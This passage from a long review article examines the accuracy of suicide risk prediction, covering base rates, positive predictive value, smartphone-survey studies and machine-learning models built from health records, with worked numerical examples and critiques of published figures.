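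Pokorny was more troubled by false positives than by missed deaths. He wrote that a test that found only half the future suicides would be very helpful if it flagged nobody else. His own tests would have labelled up to a quarter of all patients as future suicides, and he judged that the drawbacks ruled this out.

He blamed both the low base rate and the low sensitivity and specificity of his methods, and his data support both explanations. Bryan's imaginary test would have found 66 of the 67 suicides with about 47 false positives, a PPV of 58%. Most of the 773 actual false positives were therefore due to weak predictors.

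Later studies had similar problems. Nielssen and colleagues describe a study of 1,906 patients with mood disorders in which none of the 46 suicides occurred in the high-risk group. They also cite a US Army model for predicting suicide in the year after psychiatric hospitalization. The soldiers it classified as high risk were about 22 times as likely as the others to die by suicide in that year, but only 1.3% of them did.

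*The Prediction of Suicide* (1984) called the statistics of rare events an "inexorable constraint" on profiles of people who will die by suicide. It still said that clinicians can recognize people at increased risk and that diagnosis and treatment can prevent suicide. These claims are compatible because a clinician can correctly judge a patient's risk to be five times the average without expecting that patient to die by suicide.

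### What a false alarm costs

A test with a low PPV can still be useful. Screening for uncommon diseases often produces more false alarms than true ones, and doctors can accept this when a second test will quickly sort the patients. Suicide has no such second test. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns* compares it with lung cancer. If a middle-aged smoker coughs up blood, a biopsy can settle whether he has cancer, because the disease is either already present or not. Whether a teenage smoker will develop cancer decades later depends partly on chance, so no test can settle it now. A flagged psychiatric patient is more like the teenager, so any response has to be acceptable for everyone who is flagged.

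Adding more risk factors hardly improves suicide prediction. That paper concludes from this that most of the uncertainty about suicide comes from chance, which goes too far because information that nobody has recorded might still help.

Whether a PPV is tolerable therefore depends on how the harm and cost of the response compare with its benefit. If a hospital detained all 2,117 flagged patients in the worked case for a year, it would prevent at most 27 deaths and lock up 2,090 people who would not have died by suicide. Nielssen and colleagues consider such detention impossible because of the number of people and the time involved, and argue that assessed risk alone can't justify coercive treatment.

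Suppose instead that staff phone patients regularly and that the calls prevent one suicide in five. The hospital would have to call about 390 flagged patients, or about 1,870 unflagged patients, to prevent one death. Calling either group could be worthwhile if the calls are cheap and welcome. If the hospital can't call everyone, the flag helps it choose whom to call, even though nearly all flagged patients would not die by suicide anyway.

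*Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients* quantifies this trade-off in the United States for two responses. One is active contact and follow-up, in which staff keep in touch with the patient. The other is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a more expensive talking treatment.

| Response | PPV needed when predicting suicide | PPV needed when predicting attempts |
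|---|---|---|
| Active contact and follow-up | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| CBT | 0.2% | 1.7% |

The thresholds for suicide are lower because preventing a death is worth more than preventing a non-fatal attempt. They are far below the 80% that Carter and Spittal suggested as a rule of thumb, and the worked case's PPV of 1.3% exceeds both. But the estimates are imprecise. At a specificity of 95%, a model would need a sensitivity of at least 36% for CBT to be cost-effective, with an interval from 23% to 60%. The thresholds also depend on how well the treatments work, and the calculation was for primary care patients, not people leaving a psychiatric hospital.

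Nielssen and colleagues accept that an effective and benign treatment could be offered to a high-risk group despite the false positives. But they argue that it would then be hard to justify withholding it from low-risk patients, who are also far more likely to die by suicide than the general public. The figures above give this argument some support, because the unflagged patients in the worked case have a risk of 0.27%, which exceeds both thresholds for suicide. On cost-effectiveness alone, they might also qualify for follow-up and CBT. A flag would matter mainly where there are too few staff to treat everyone, or where a treatment is so costly that only the higher risk justifies it.

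Fanshawe and Fazel see another use for modest predictions. A clinician who learns that a patient's risk is 5% to 10% rather than 1% may then decide to treat problems such as suicidal thoughts, or to write a safety plan with the patient. Both steps are reasonable even if the patient would never have attempted suicide.

### Attempts and repeated self-harm

False positives make up a smaller share of flags when the outcome is more common. In the pooled studies of clinicians' predictions, 14% of patients harmed themselves again. A test with the same 56% sensitivity and 79% specificity would have a PPV of 31% in such a group, with about two false positives per correct flag. Carter and colleagues found a similar contrast in real scales, with PPVs of 5.5% for suicide and 26% for self-harm.

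The difference is especially large in the US veterans' health system, which uses a model to flag the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, the model flagged an average of 6,276 patients a month in 2018. This group averaged 3.4 suicides a month, but about 325 attempts or suicides. The PPV was thus about 0.05% for suicide and 5% for attempts and suicides combined.

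Researchers can't assume that predicting suicide attempts also identifies the people who will die by suicide, because the two outcomes affect partly different people. In the PHQ-9 study, younger patients were more likely to attempt suicide, while men were more likely than women to die by it. Fanshawe and Fazel also question whether clinicians would change a patient's care because of a prediction about a less serious outcome.

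## Old measurements, changing states and undisclosed thoughts

The rarity of suicide explains why most flagged patients do not die by it, but not why risk factors have such low AUCs. Many researchers blame the measurements. A typical study assessed people once, often on characteristics that hardly change, and then waited years for an act that may follow a crisis lasting only a few hours. It also relied on people to disclose suicidal thoughts, and about half of those who have them never do. Smartphones now let researchers question people several times a day, and a few studies have tested whether more recent answers predict better.

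### Knowing who is at risk but not when

Matthew Nock, a psychologist who leads a suicide research laboratory at Harvard, says in the university's article *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (FAS Current, 2026) that suicidal states are transient for the vast majority of people. If he is right, a stable trait can at best identify people who are prone to crises.

An invented example shows how much this reduces accuracy. Researchers observe psychiatric patients for 100,000 patient-weeks (a patient-week is one patient observed for one week). Half of those weeks come from patients with a lasting trait that doubles the frequency of crises, from 1% of weeks to 2%. The chance of a suicide attempt is 5% in a crisis week and 0.02% in any other week, which gives about 95 attempts.

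| Flag | Patient-weeks flagged | Attempts found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the trait | 50,000 | 60 of 95 | 0.57 |
| Patient is in a crisis that week | 1,500 | 75 of 95 | 0.89 |

Patients with the trait have twice as many crises, yet the trait's AUC is about the same as the averages in the 2017 meta-analysis. Researchers get the higher AUC only if they assess the patient in the week of the crisis. A patient's answers in January can reveal a crisis that month, but by June those answers may reveal little more than whether the patient has the trait.

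The long wait before follow-up does not fully explain the poor predictions. In *Predicting Imminent Suicidal Thoughts and Nonfatal Attempts*, Ribeiro, Huang and colleagues (2019) assessed 1,021 people at high risk and followed them up after 3, 14 and 28 days, with more than 90% responding each time. Many single factors still predicted poorly. *Short-Term Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, a summary from the MSRC, a US military research consortium, concludes that such factors may not be enough on their own to predict even imminent risk.

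Answers from a single assessment can also stay useful for longer than the explanation implies. In *Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report* (2022), a model using what patients reported at one emergency department visit had an AUC of 0.76 for attempts within a month and 0.77 for attempts within six months. The six-month count includes the first month's attempts, which would hide some of any decline in accuracy, but the model should have done worse if the answers went out of date within days. The case for monitoring therefore depends on whether repeated answers improve prediction beyond what one good interview allows.

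### Suicidal thoughts that change within hours

In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), participants repeatedly report what they are thinking and feeling as they go about their day, so they don't have to remember it weeks later. Kleiman, Turner and Fedor (2017) surveyed participants by smartphone several times a day and found that suicidal ideation and its risk factors often vary considerably over as little as 4 to 8 hours. A patient could truthfully deny having suicidal thoughts at a morning appointment and have strong ones that evening.

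Half of the people who die by suicide saw a clinician in their final month, according to FAS Current. Nock's explanation is that suicidal thoughts come and go, so scheduled appointments can miss them. That is plausible, but the figure would be the same if patients had hidden their thoughts, or if clinicians had recognized the danger but failed to prevent the death.

Fluctuation also weakens prediction by making a single reading a poor estimate of a person's usual level. Suppose that people who will attempt suicide have an average level of hopelessness half a standard deviation above that of other patients. If researchers knew everyone's true average, the AUC would be 0.64. If each person's hopelessness varies around their average as much as the averages vary between people, one reading gives an AUC of only 0.60, while the mean of ten readings gives 0.63. Repeated surveys can therefore improve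 prediction even if the timing of the changes doesn't help predict attempts.

A pilot study of 83 psychiatric inpatients shows how hard it is to separate these two benefits. The researchers reported that models including changes in suicidal thinking best predicted suicide attempts after discharge, and that rapid changes were particularly informative. But according to HCPLive, a medical news site, models based on average levels and models based on changes both had a mean AUC of 0.93. With so few patients, either figure could easily be too high.

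### Undisclosed thoughts and attempts without warning

Better timing can't help if people don't answer truthfully. Teismann and colleagues report that about 50% to 60% of people affected do not disclose their suicidal ideation or behaviour to others. This fits the 2019 review of suicidal ideation, in which only 41% of the people who died by suicide had expressed such thoughts when assessed. If 55% of future attempters never disclose, a method that flags only people who disclose can't have a sensitivity above 45%, however often it is used.

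The estimate concerns disclosure to other people, though, and some patients may tell an app what they would not tell a doctor. Others may tell it less if they know that a clinician might call them about an answer. Studies that recruit people after treatment for suicidal thoughts can't settle this question, because many of those people have already disclosed such thoughts.

Some people may attempt suicide without earlier suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues cite surveys in which 11% to 17% of respondents said that neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan had preceded their attempt. A suicide attempt requires some intent to die, so in these cases the thought and the act presumably came very close together. If the figures are accurate, any method that relies on earlier ideation would have a sensitivity of at most 83% to 89%. But respondents were recalling a past attempt, and they could easily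 have forgotten or left out a brief thought.

A person without suicidal thoughts may still have changed in other ways. FAS Current describes research from Nock's laboratory in which 90% of people who had survived a suicide attempt recalled an urge to relieve psychological agitation and pain. Asking about agitation might therefore help detect people who don't have suicidal thoughts yet, or who would deny having them.

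Phones can also collect data without users having to answer questions. *Using Smartphone GPS Data to Detect the Risk of Adolescent Suicidal Thoughts* (2025) followed 186 high-risk adolescents for six months. When they spent more time at home than was usual for them, their odds of a suicidal event (an attempt, an emergency department visit or a psychiatric hospital stay) in the next week were about twice as high. Comparing each adolescent with their own average is a sensible way to detect changes, but a doubling of the odds is about as weak as the single factors in the older research. People also stay at home because of illness, holidays and bad weather.

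The text people type may be more specific. *In their own words* (2026) analysed the outgoing text of five adolescents who went into hospital during a suicidal crisis, with an average of 21,000 entries each over six months. In four of the five, suicide-related language and negative sentiment increased in the ten days before. The same signals also occurred at other times, so an alarm based on them would also have gone off outside the crises, though five cases are far too few to estimate how often.

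### Predicting tomorrow's suicidal thoughts

Daily surveys have had more success in predicting suicidal thoughts, which are much easier to predict than attempts. In *Predicting short-term suicidal thoughts in adolescents using machine learning*, Czyz, Koo and colleagues (2023) texted a short survey every evening to 78 adolescents for four weeks after a psychiatric hospital stay. The adolescents completed 1,621 of 2,184 possible surveys (74%). The researchers then tried to predict whether each adolescent would report any suicidal thoughts the next day.

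They used decision trees, which repeatedly split the observations using yes/no questions, such as whether hopelessness exceeds some level. The simpler version used the previous day's scores on ten risk and protective factors. The second version replaced each score with the person's average so far and that day's deviation from it. It could therefore distinguish an adolescent who had suddenly become hopeless from one who had felt equally hopeless all month.

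| Information used | AUC with duration of suicidal thoughts | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous day's scores | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Personal average and deviation from it | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Czyz and colleagues cross-validated the trees and kept each adolescent's surveys together in one part of the data, so they never tested a tree on someone whose answers had helped build it. These AUCs are better evidence than many in this field, though all the adolescents came from one small pilot study.

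The last column shows how much the predictions depend on using earlier suicidal thoughts to predict later ones. People who had suicidal thoughts for hours today are likely to have some tomorrow, and the same person answers both surveys in much the same way. Attempts are rarer than suicidal thoughts and require going from thinking to acting.

The AUC also combines a model's ability to tell adolescents apart with its ability to tell which days are worse for each of them. It is based on pairs of days, one followed by suicidal thoughts and one not, and the two days can belong to different adolescents. If some adolescents have suicidal thoughts almost every day and others almost never do, a model can rank most pairs correctly just by knowing who has them often. The improvement from adding personal averages may partly reflect this. A clinician who already knows which patients have frequent suicidal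 thoughts needs to know which days are worse, and an AUC of 0.86 doesn't show how well the model predicts that.

### More than 77,000 surveys after discharge

The most direct test so far of predicting attempts this way is a study by Nock and 20 co-authors in the October 2026 issue of the *Journal of Psychopathology and Clinical Science*. They recruited adults who had received psychiatric treatment in an emergency department, and people aged 12 to 19 who had received inpatient treatment for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. After participants were discharged, an app offered them six surveys a day for three months, then one a day for another three.

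Each survey had 20 questions answered on a slider from 0 to 10. Three were about the urge to attempt suicide, the intent to do so and the ability to resist the urge, and 17 were about emotions and moods. The researchers also used the time people took to start and finish a survey. According to FAS Current, they predicted 75% of suicide attempts and 87% of "suicide-related events" in the week before they happened. The second category also includes hospitalizations to prevent an attempt.

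Both percentages are sensitivities. The university's article does not give the number of attempts, AUC, specificity, PPV or validation method. Papers by members of Nock's group, which appear to use the same data, provide some of this context.

*Latent Similarity Gaussian Processes* (Yacoby, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 76,798 surveys from 497 patients, 81.7% of whom had no suicide-related event. About 91 patients had at least one, and fewer than that may have attempted suicide. With numbers this small, a few more or fewer correct predictions can noticeably change the percentages. For example, if there had been 60 attempts, a sensitivity of 75% would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 63% to 84%.

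The surveys also have large gaps. *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations on Compact State Spaces* (2025) reports that 623 people enrolled, so the 497 patients exclude about a fifth of them. A participant who answered every survey for six months would have completed about 630 surveys. The 497 patients averaged about 155, a quarter of that, although they were paid a dollar for each one.

Not completing surveys may be a warning sign, since it was an important predictor of attempts in the inpatient pilot. But Yacoby and colleagues make each forecast from a completed survey, so a suicide-related event after a week without a completed survey can't count as a missed prediction. If Nock's team scored its forecasts the same way, the 87% refers only to events that followed at least one answered survey.

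### Different patients, different warning signs

Hang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Forecasts of Suicide Attempts for Patients with Little Data*, give fuller accuracy figures for some related models, though not for the model in Nock's paper. They selected 75 patients who had suicide-related events and tested whether models could identify the surveys completed in the week before an event. Single models fitted to everyone identified only 5% to 22% of those surveys, while separate models for each patient identified 34% to 46%.

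This suggests that warning signs differ between people. A high agitation score might precede one patient's attempts but be ordinary for another, and a model that averages the two patients will predict poorly for both. A separate model for each patient avoids this problem, but it has to be trained on that patient's own events, so it can't help someone who has just enrolled. It also overfits when the patient has answered few surveys.

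The researchers therefore tried a compromise in which predictions for each patient also draw on data from others whose answers relate to risk in a similar way. This approach had an AUC of 0.85, a sensitivity of 37%, a specificity of 97% and a PPV of 73%. Hang and colleagues give two reasons not to expect the same performance in practice.

Everyone in the sample had an event, so the base rate was far higher than among all the patients the study enrolled. The sensitivity, specificity and PPV imply that about 18% of the surveys came in the week before an event. If that share were 3%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 28%.

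The researchers also didn't split the data by time. A person's Tuesday morning survey could be in the training data and their survey from that afternoon in the test data, with nearly the same answers and the same event a few days later. The model would then have an advantage no clinician has, because it would have learned from the week it was supposed to predict.

Yacoby and colleagues later developed the idea of borrowing from similar patients and tested it on the larger group. Their model ranked each patient's weeks better than a single model for all patients or a separate model for each, with the largest gains for patients whose first event came in the test data. They calculated performance within each patient, so a model couldn't score well just by identifying high-risk patients. That is the right way to test an explanation based on changing states, but outperforming other models doesn't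 establish that the forecasts are accurate enough to use.

### What 87% sensitivity leaves open

A model that flagged every patient every week would have a sensitivity of 100%. To interpret 87%, a reader has to know how often the model flags weeks that no event follows. The table below shows three possibilities for 10,000 patient-weeks, 100 of which lead to a suicide-related event. This base rate of 1% is roughly what would result if 91 of 497 patients had an event within six months and some of the others stopped answering.

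| Specificity | Events found | False alarms | PPV | AUC from this one cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87 | 495 | 15% | 0.91 |
| 80% | 87 | 1,980 | 4% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 87 | 4,950 | 2% | 0.69 |

The first row would be a large improvement on the scales and models of the previous fifty years, while the last would be an ordinary result with a low cut-off. For comparison, the best one-month model in the earlier emergency department study flagged the quarter of patients with the highest scores and found 65% of attempts with a PPV of 31%, which implies a specificity of about 80%. The 75% in the new study is higher, but whether the new model is more accurate depends on how many people it flags.

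Frequent surveys create more opportunities for false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 5% of surveys and its errors are independent, a patient who answers ten surveys in an uneventful week has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, errors would cluster in certain patients and on bad days, so a smaller share of weeks would be affected. Even so, a model with 95% specificity per survey can have much lower specificity per week, and its sensitivity can be much higher per event than per survey.

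Even when measured several times a day, agitation doesn't seem to be a strong predictor by itself, which fits the older research rather well. FAS Current reports that in the study, each additional point of agitation raised the likelihood of an attempt by 11%, a much stronger link than for depression. Going from 0 to 10 would then multiply the likelihood by about 2.8. If agitation scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, this effect would correspond to an AUC of about 0.59. Any large gain must therefore come from combining agitation with other answers or with the patient's own history.

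### When the monitoring changes the outcome

The study had a real-time alert system so that staff could intervene if a participant reported high suicidal intent. Collecting such answers and ignoring them would be hard to justify. But an intervention can change the outcome the model is meant to predict, and the resulting error can go in either direction.

If an alert leads to a phone call that prevents an attempt, the correct warning is counted as a false positive and the model looks less accurate. If the call instead persuades the patient to go to hospital, the hospitalization counts as a suicide-related event, and the model looks more accurate even though its alert helped cause that event.

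The second effect could explain part of the difference between 75% and 87%. If both figures come from one model with one cut-off, the model must have predicted well over 87% of the hospitalizations to raise the combined figure to 87%. Even if it predicted all of them, hospitalizations would have to make up at least 48% of all the events. The 75% for attempts is therefore the better guide to how well the surveys predict suicidal behaviour, though alerts could have affected that number too.

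Staff also monitored the adolescents in the daily-survey study. *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth* (2026), from the same pilot project, explains that on-call clinicians contacted anyone who reported a suicide attempt, or suicidal thoughts with intent or a plan, so some of the next day's answers may reflect a conversation with a clinician. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording every alert and how staff responded, and by reporting attempts and hospitalizations separately.

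### Missing knowledge or chance

The psychiatrist Matthew Large and his colleagues doubt that better measurement will solve most of the problem. In *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment*, they distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more information, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, like the throw of a die. They attribute aleatory uncertainty to the course of a patient's illness, impulsive decisions and future circumstances.

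Their argument rests on the finding that adding risk factors hardly improves prediction. Among psychiatric patients, single factors such as hopelessness or a past attempt have had pooled odds ratios of about 4 for suicide, close to the 4.84 for combined models. They reason that if the main obstacle were a lack of knowledge about patients, adding more information should have improved prediction more.

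But the additional factors were mostly of the same kinds as the first ones, and researchers usually recorded them only once. Even if ten facts about a patient's history predict no better than two, a fact recorded the night before an attempt might still improve the prediction. The evidence supports a limit on what one assessment can predict about the following years, but it doesn't show that most of the uncertainty is chance.

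What counts as chance also depends on when someone makes the prediction. A clinician who sees a patient today can't foresee a quarrel next Thursday, but the patient can report it in a survey that evening, and a new prediction can then take it into account. Large's view could therefore be right about five-year forecasts and too pessimistic about next-day ones.

The two views imply different maximum AUCs. Even if a model used every patient's exact true risk, chance would limit its AUC. The table shows two invented groups of 2,000 patients. Each group has about 19 attempts in a given period.

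| Group | Patients at lower risk | Patients at higher risk | AUC if every true risk is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk spread widely | 1,800 at 0.5% | 200 at 5% | 0.72 |
| Risk concentrated | 1,960 at 0.05% | 40 at 45% | 0.97 |

In the first group, lower-risk patients make nearly half of the attempts. Nothing measurable beforehand distinguishes those who will attempt suicide from the other lower-risk patients, so no additional survey or sensor could raise the AUC. In the second group, 40 people make almost all of the attempts, and a model that performs poorly has not yet identified them.

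If Large and colleagues are right, patients resemble the first group, so accuracy should improve a little with frequent surveys and then level off, and models using quite different data should reach about the same maximum AUC. If missing knowledge is the main problem, accuracy should keep rising as measurements become more frequent and depend less on what patients disclose, and the improvement should hold for new patients and later weeks. The results from Nock's group favour the second view if their specificity turns out to be high. The existing AUCs are not enough to settle the question, because even an AUC of 0.85 in a sample chosen for its suicide-related events is little evidence of the risks in an ordinary clinic.

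In either case, survey timing limits what can be recorded. Six surveys spread over 16 waking hours are about three hours apart, and most patients answer only some of them. When a person goes from the first suicidal thought to an attempt within minutes, no survey will come in time to record the thought, even if it is measurable in principle.

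## Machine-learning models measured against the old baseline

Most machine-learning models of suicide risk use information that hospitals and insurers already hold, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits. Developers often report AUCs of 0.80 or more, compared with an average of about 0.58 for single risk factors. Much of that gap comes from differences in whom and what the studies compared. Some models do rank people better than rating scales or screening, but by a smaller margin. A model that works in one health system can also do poorly in another.

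### From patient records to a risk score

A team building such a model starts with past patients whose outcomes it knows. It labels each patient, or each visit, by whether a suicide attempt or death followed within a set period, such as 90 days. It then collects what the records contained before that period began. The dates have to be right, because a diagnosis entered after an attempt would reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

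This produces a table with one row per patient or visit and often hundreds of columns. The team then fits a rule that turns each row into a risk score. One common method, the LASSO, is logistic regression with a penalty for large weights. The program looks for the weights b₁, b₂ and so on that maximize

log-likelihood − λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

The log-likelihood measures how well the weights fit the known outcomes. The larger λ is, the more a variable must improve the fit before the program gives it any weight, so many variables get a weight of zero. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) describes LASSO models from the Mental Health Research Network (MHRN), a consortium of research centres in US health systems. The consortium started with 149 variables and 164 combinations of variables, and its final models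 kept between 30 and 104.

A random forest consists of hundreds of decision trees. The program builds each tree from a random resample of the patients and considers only a random few of the variables at each split. The trees therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A patient's score is the share of trees that predict the outcome.

The team then tests the model on patients it held out from the fitting and chooses a cut-off. Many teams flag patients with the top 5% of scores, which limits how high the PPV can be. If 0.7% of patients die by suicide, even a perfect ranking would have a PPV of only 14% at that cut-off, because there are too few deaths to fill the flagged group.

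### An early success at Vanderbilt

The model that encouraged Franklin's group came from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Over Time*, started with adults whose records contained a billing code for self-injury. Two of the researchers read the records and identified 3,250 patients who had attempted suicide and 1,917 whose self-injury was accidental, non-suicidal or impossible to classify. A random forest of 500 trees separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, a sensitivity of 95% and a PPV of 79%. Accuracy improved as the attempt approached, from 720 days before it to seven.

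The PPV is high partly because patients who had attempted suicide made up 63% of the sample, so flagging everybody would have given a PPV of 63%. Spittal and colleagues list the model's sensitivity as 98% and its specificity as 58%, which gives a positive likelihood ratio of 2.3. In a population where 2.1% of people harm themselves, that ratio would give a PPV of about 5%.

The choice of patients also limits what the AUC means. Everyone in the main analysis had a recorded self-injury, so the model had to distinguish suicide attempts from other self-injury. Walsh and his co-authors chose this comparison because the two groups share many risk factors, which makes them hard to tell apart. But a clinician usually has to find the few future attempters among patients who mostly won't injure themselves, and the AUC of 0.84 doesn't measure how well the model would do that.

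*Prediction models for suicide attempts and deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019), an early review of the wider field, covered 64 models from 17 cohort studies. Most had good overall accuracy (0.80 or more), but most of those predicting suicide deaths had a positive predictive value of 1% or less.

### Fifty-three studies of suicide and self-harm

The 2025 review by Spittal and colleagues covers 53 studies, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The reviewers pooled cohort and case-control studies separately.

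| Outcome and design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Either outcome, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. The positive predictive values, including those in the case-control row, use the cohort studies' base rates of 0.7% for suicide and 2.1% for self-harm. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as low in three of the 53 studies, high in 26 and unclear in 24. They also used the best-fitting model when a study reported several, so the pooled figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

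The AUC of 0.69 for suicide may be an exception. The reviewers calculated it from each study's counts at one cut-off, using the top 5% of scores when they had a choice, rather than by averaging the AUCs that developers reported. It is slightly lower than the average of the pooled sensitivity and specificity, 0.70, which is the AUC of a yes/no flag with those values. If the scores followed a bell curve, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an AUC of about 0.86. Somé, Noormohammadpour and Lange (2024) averaged the published AUCs in *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* and found a mean of 0.80 for suicide in longitudinal studies. The typical model's AUC is probably closer to 0.80 than to 0.69, though developers' own figures tend to be optimistic.

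Some of the review's figures for unflagged patients look wrong. It reports that 90% of unflagged patients in the case-control studies did not harm themselves. But at a base rate of 2.1%, 97.9% of all patients do not harm themselves, so the 90% figure would put unflagged patients at higher risk than the average patient. The review's own likelihood ratios imply that the figure should be above 99%. This error does not affect the PPVs.

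### How case-control studies flatter a model

Models predicting self-harm had an AUC of 0.93 in case-control studies but 0.80 in cohort studies. The choice of comparison group affects the AUC, while the share of cases in the sample does not.

Suppose future attempters average 60 on some score, other psychiatric patients 53 and healthy people 40, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The score distinguishes attempters from other patients with an AUC of 0.69 and from healthy people with an AUC of 0.92. A cohort study of a psychiatric clinic has to include the other patients, but a case-control study can leave them out.

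Research on young people shows the same effect. *Predicting the first onset of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* tested a model on adolescents with no history of suicidal thoughts or behaviors. Its AUC was 0.73 against healthy controls and 0.63 against clinical controls. *Classification of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children* found a similar drop, from 0.80 to 0.71, using children's own reports. In the same study, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.58 for distinguishing children who had attempted suicide from those who had only thought about it. This last comparison is the closest to the problem clinicians face, since many of the patients they worry about already have suicidal thoughts.

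Some of the case-control studies in the 2025 review did not try to predict future behavior. Fernandes and colleagues built a program to find suicidal ideation and attempts already described in psychiatric records, and Edgcomb and colleagues tested ways of identifying which children's emergency visits were suicide-related. Another study compared the blood counts of people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt with those of healthy people, but the attempt itself may have affected those counts. A model in such a study can have a high AUC without being able to predict what a patient will do next.

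### Testing "0.58 then, 0.85 now"

Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin compared earlier machine-learning results with the AUC of 0.58 for isolated risk factors, and similar comparisons have been common since. The 0.58 is an average over single factors, often with years of follow-up. The machine-learning figure usually comes from the best of several models, which combines dozens or hundreds of factors and may predict a different outcome over a shorter period. A fairer baseline is the AUC of about 0.60 to 0.75 for traditional scales and models in patients. Corke and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.79 for traditional and machine-learning models together, but most of these models were tested on the same patients used to build them.

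*A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide* (Schafer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) compares machine learning with four groups of psychological and biological theories. According to one group, for example, hopelessness leads depressed people to suicide. The table shows the paper's pooled odds ratios converted to AUCs, using formulas that assume normally distributed scores.

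| Outcome | Theories: odds ratio | Equivalent AUC | Machine learning: odds ratio | Equivalent AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 2.87 | 0.66 | 13.8 | 0.85 |
| Attempt | 1.43 | 0.56 | 99 | 0.96 |
| Death | 1.08 | 0.51 | 17.3 | 0.87 |

Schafer and colleagues' comparison is uneven, despite its title. The studies of theories mostly tested one construct at a time, although the theories describe several acting together. Schafer and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that combining such weak predictors would give excellent prediction. They also required the studies of theories to be longitudinal but accepted cross-sectional studies of machine learning, where a model may only have to identify people who already have the outcome.

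The odds ratio of 99 for attempts is especially doubtful. It pools 27 results, but the reviewers list only five included studies on attempts, and they did not adjust for results that came from the same study. One of the five is the Vanderbilt study, and another, by Fernandes and colleagues, looked for attempts already in the records.

Converting an odds ratio to an AUC can also exaggerate a model's accuracy. At the cut-off that Spittal and colleagues list, the Vanderbilt model's sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 58% give an odds ratio of about 80, which the formulas would convert to an AUC of 0.96, but the model's actual AUC was 0.84. A cut-off that catches nearly every case can have a huge odds ratio even if it wrongly flags 42% of the comparison group.

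Comparing algorithms on the same data would show whether machine learning itself adds anything beyond a larger number of variables. Somé and colleagues can't settle this because their results for each method come from different studies. Their table of means gives logistic regression an AUC of 0.85 and random forests 0.80, while their text describes logistic regression as generally worse than the other methods. *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning* (Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on one set of Maryland records. Several newer algorithms, especially one that builds decision trees in sequence, gave a better trade-off between PPV and sensitivity than logistic regression for predicting suicide. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the algorithms, but this comparison used data from only one state.

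### Two imported models and existing screening

Haroz and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by testing different methods on the same patients, outcome and period. They worked with the White Mountain Apache Tribe and an Indian Health Service unit in the south-western United States. They tested two models, built elsewhere by other teams, on about 331,600 visits by 13,761 adults, 94% of whom were American Indian or Alaska Native.

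The models were compared with the unit's existing screening. A visit counted as flagged if the patient had a positive screening questionnaire or a diagnosis of suicidal ideation in the previous 90 days, or any earlier recorded attempt. The last column below shows both models at the screening's sensitivity, 36.7%.

| Method | AUC for attempts within 90 days (95% confidence interval) | PPV at equal sensitivity |
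|---|---|---|
| MHRN model | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85) | 2.0% |
| Vanderbilt model | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) | 0.6% |
| Existing screening | 0.66 (0.63 to 0.70) | 2.5% |

The MHRN model has by far the highest AUC, yet at equal sensitivity its flags were correct no more often than the screening's. The model gives a score with many possible cut-offs, while the screening gives only a yes or no. An attempt followed about 0.3% of visits, which implies that at this sensitivity the model wrongly flagged about 5% of the visits not followed by an attempt, and the screening about 4%. If the model were used only as a yes/no flag at that cut-off, its AUC would be about 0.66, the same as the screening's.

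The model's real advantage is that a hospital can lower its cut-off to find more patients, which isn't possible with the screening. At a cut-off that detects 70% of the visits that preceded an attempt, staff would evaluate 123 flagged visits for each correct one, compared with 50 at a cut-off that matches the screening's sensitivity. The screening also flagged none of the suicide deaths, while the MHRN model had an AUC of 0.86 for them, but only 37 patients died.

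The Vanderbilt model had a slightly higher AUC than the screening but a much lower PPV. It is a random forest that developed out of the 2017 study. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues had already tested it in live use at Vanderbilt (*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, 2021). Several of its main variables were nearly useless in the new setting. Body mass index, for example, fell from third in importance to 810th among the Apache unit's patients. Haroz and colleagues suspect that the model relied too much on counts of administrative codes, which reflect how local doctors work and bill as well as how ill their patients are. The MHRN model used fewer variables, chosen for their known links with suicide, and a depression diagnosis was the most important one in both settings.

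Both models also gave inaccurate probabilities until the team recalibrated them by adjusting the scores so that, for example, about 2% of visits with a predicted risk of 2% were followed by an attempt. Recalibration requires local data on outcomes but not a new ranking.

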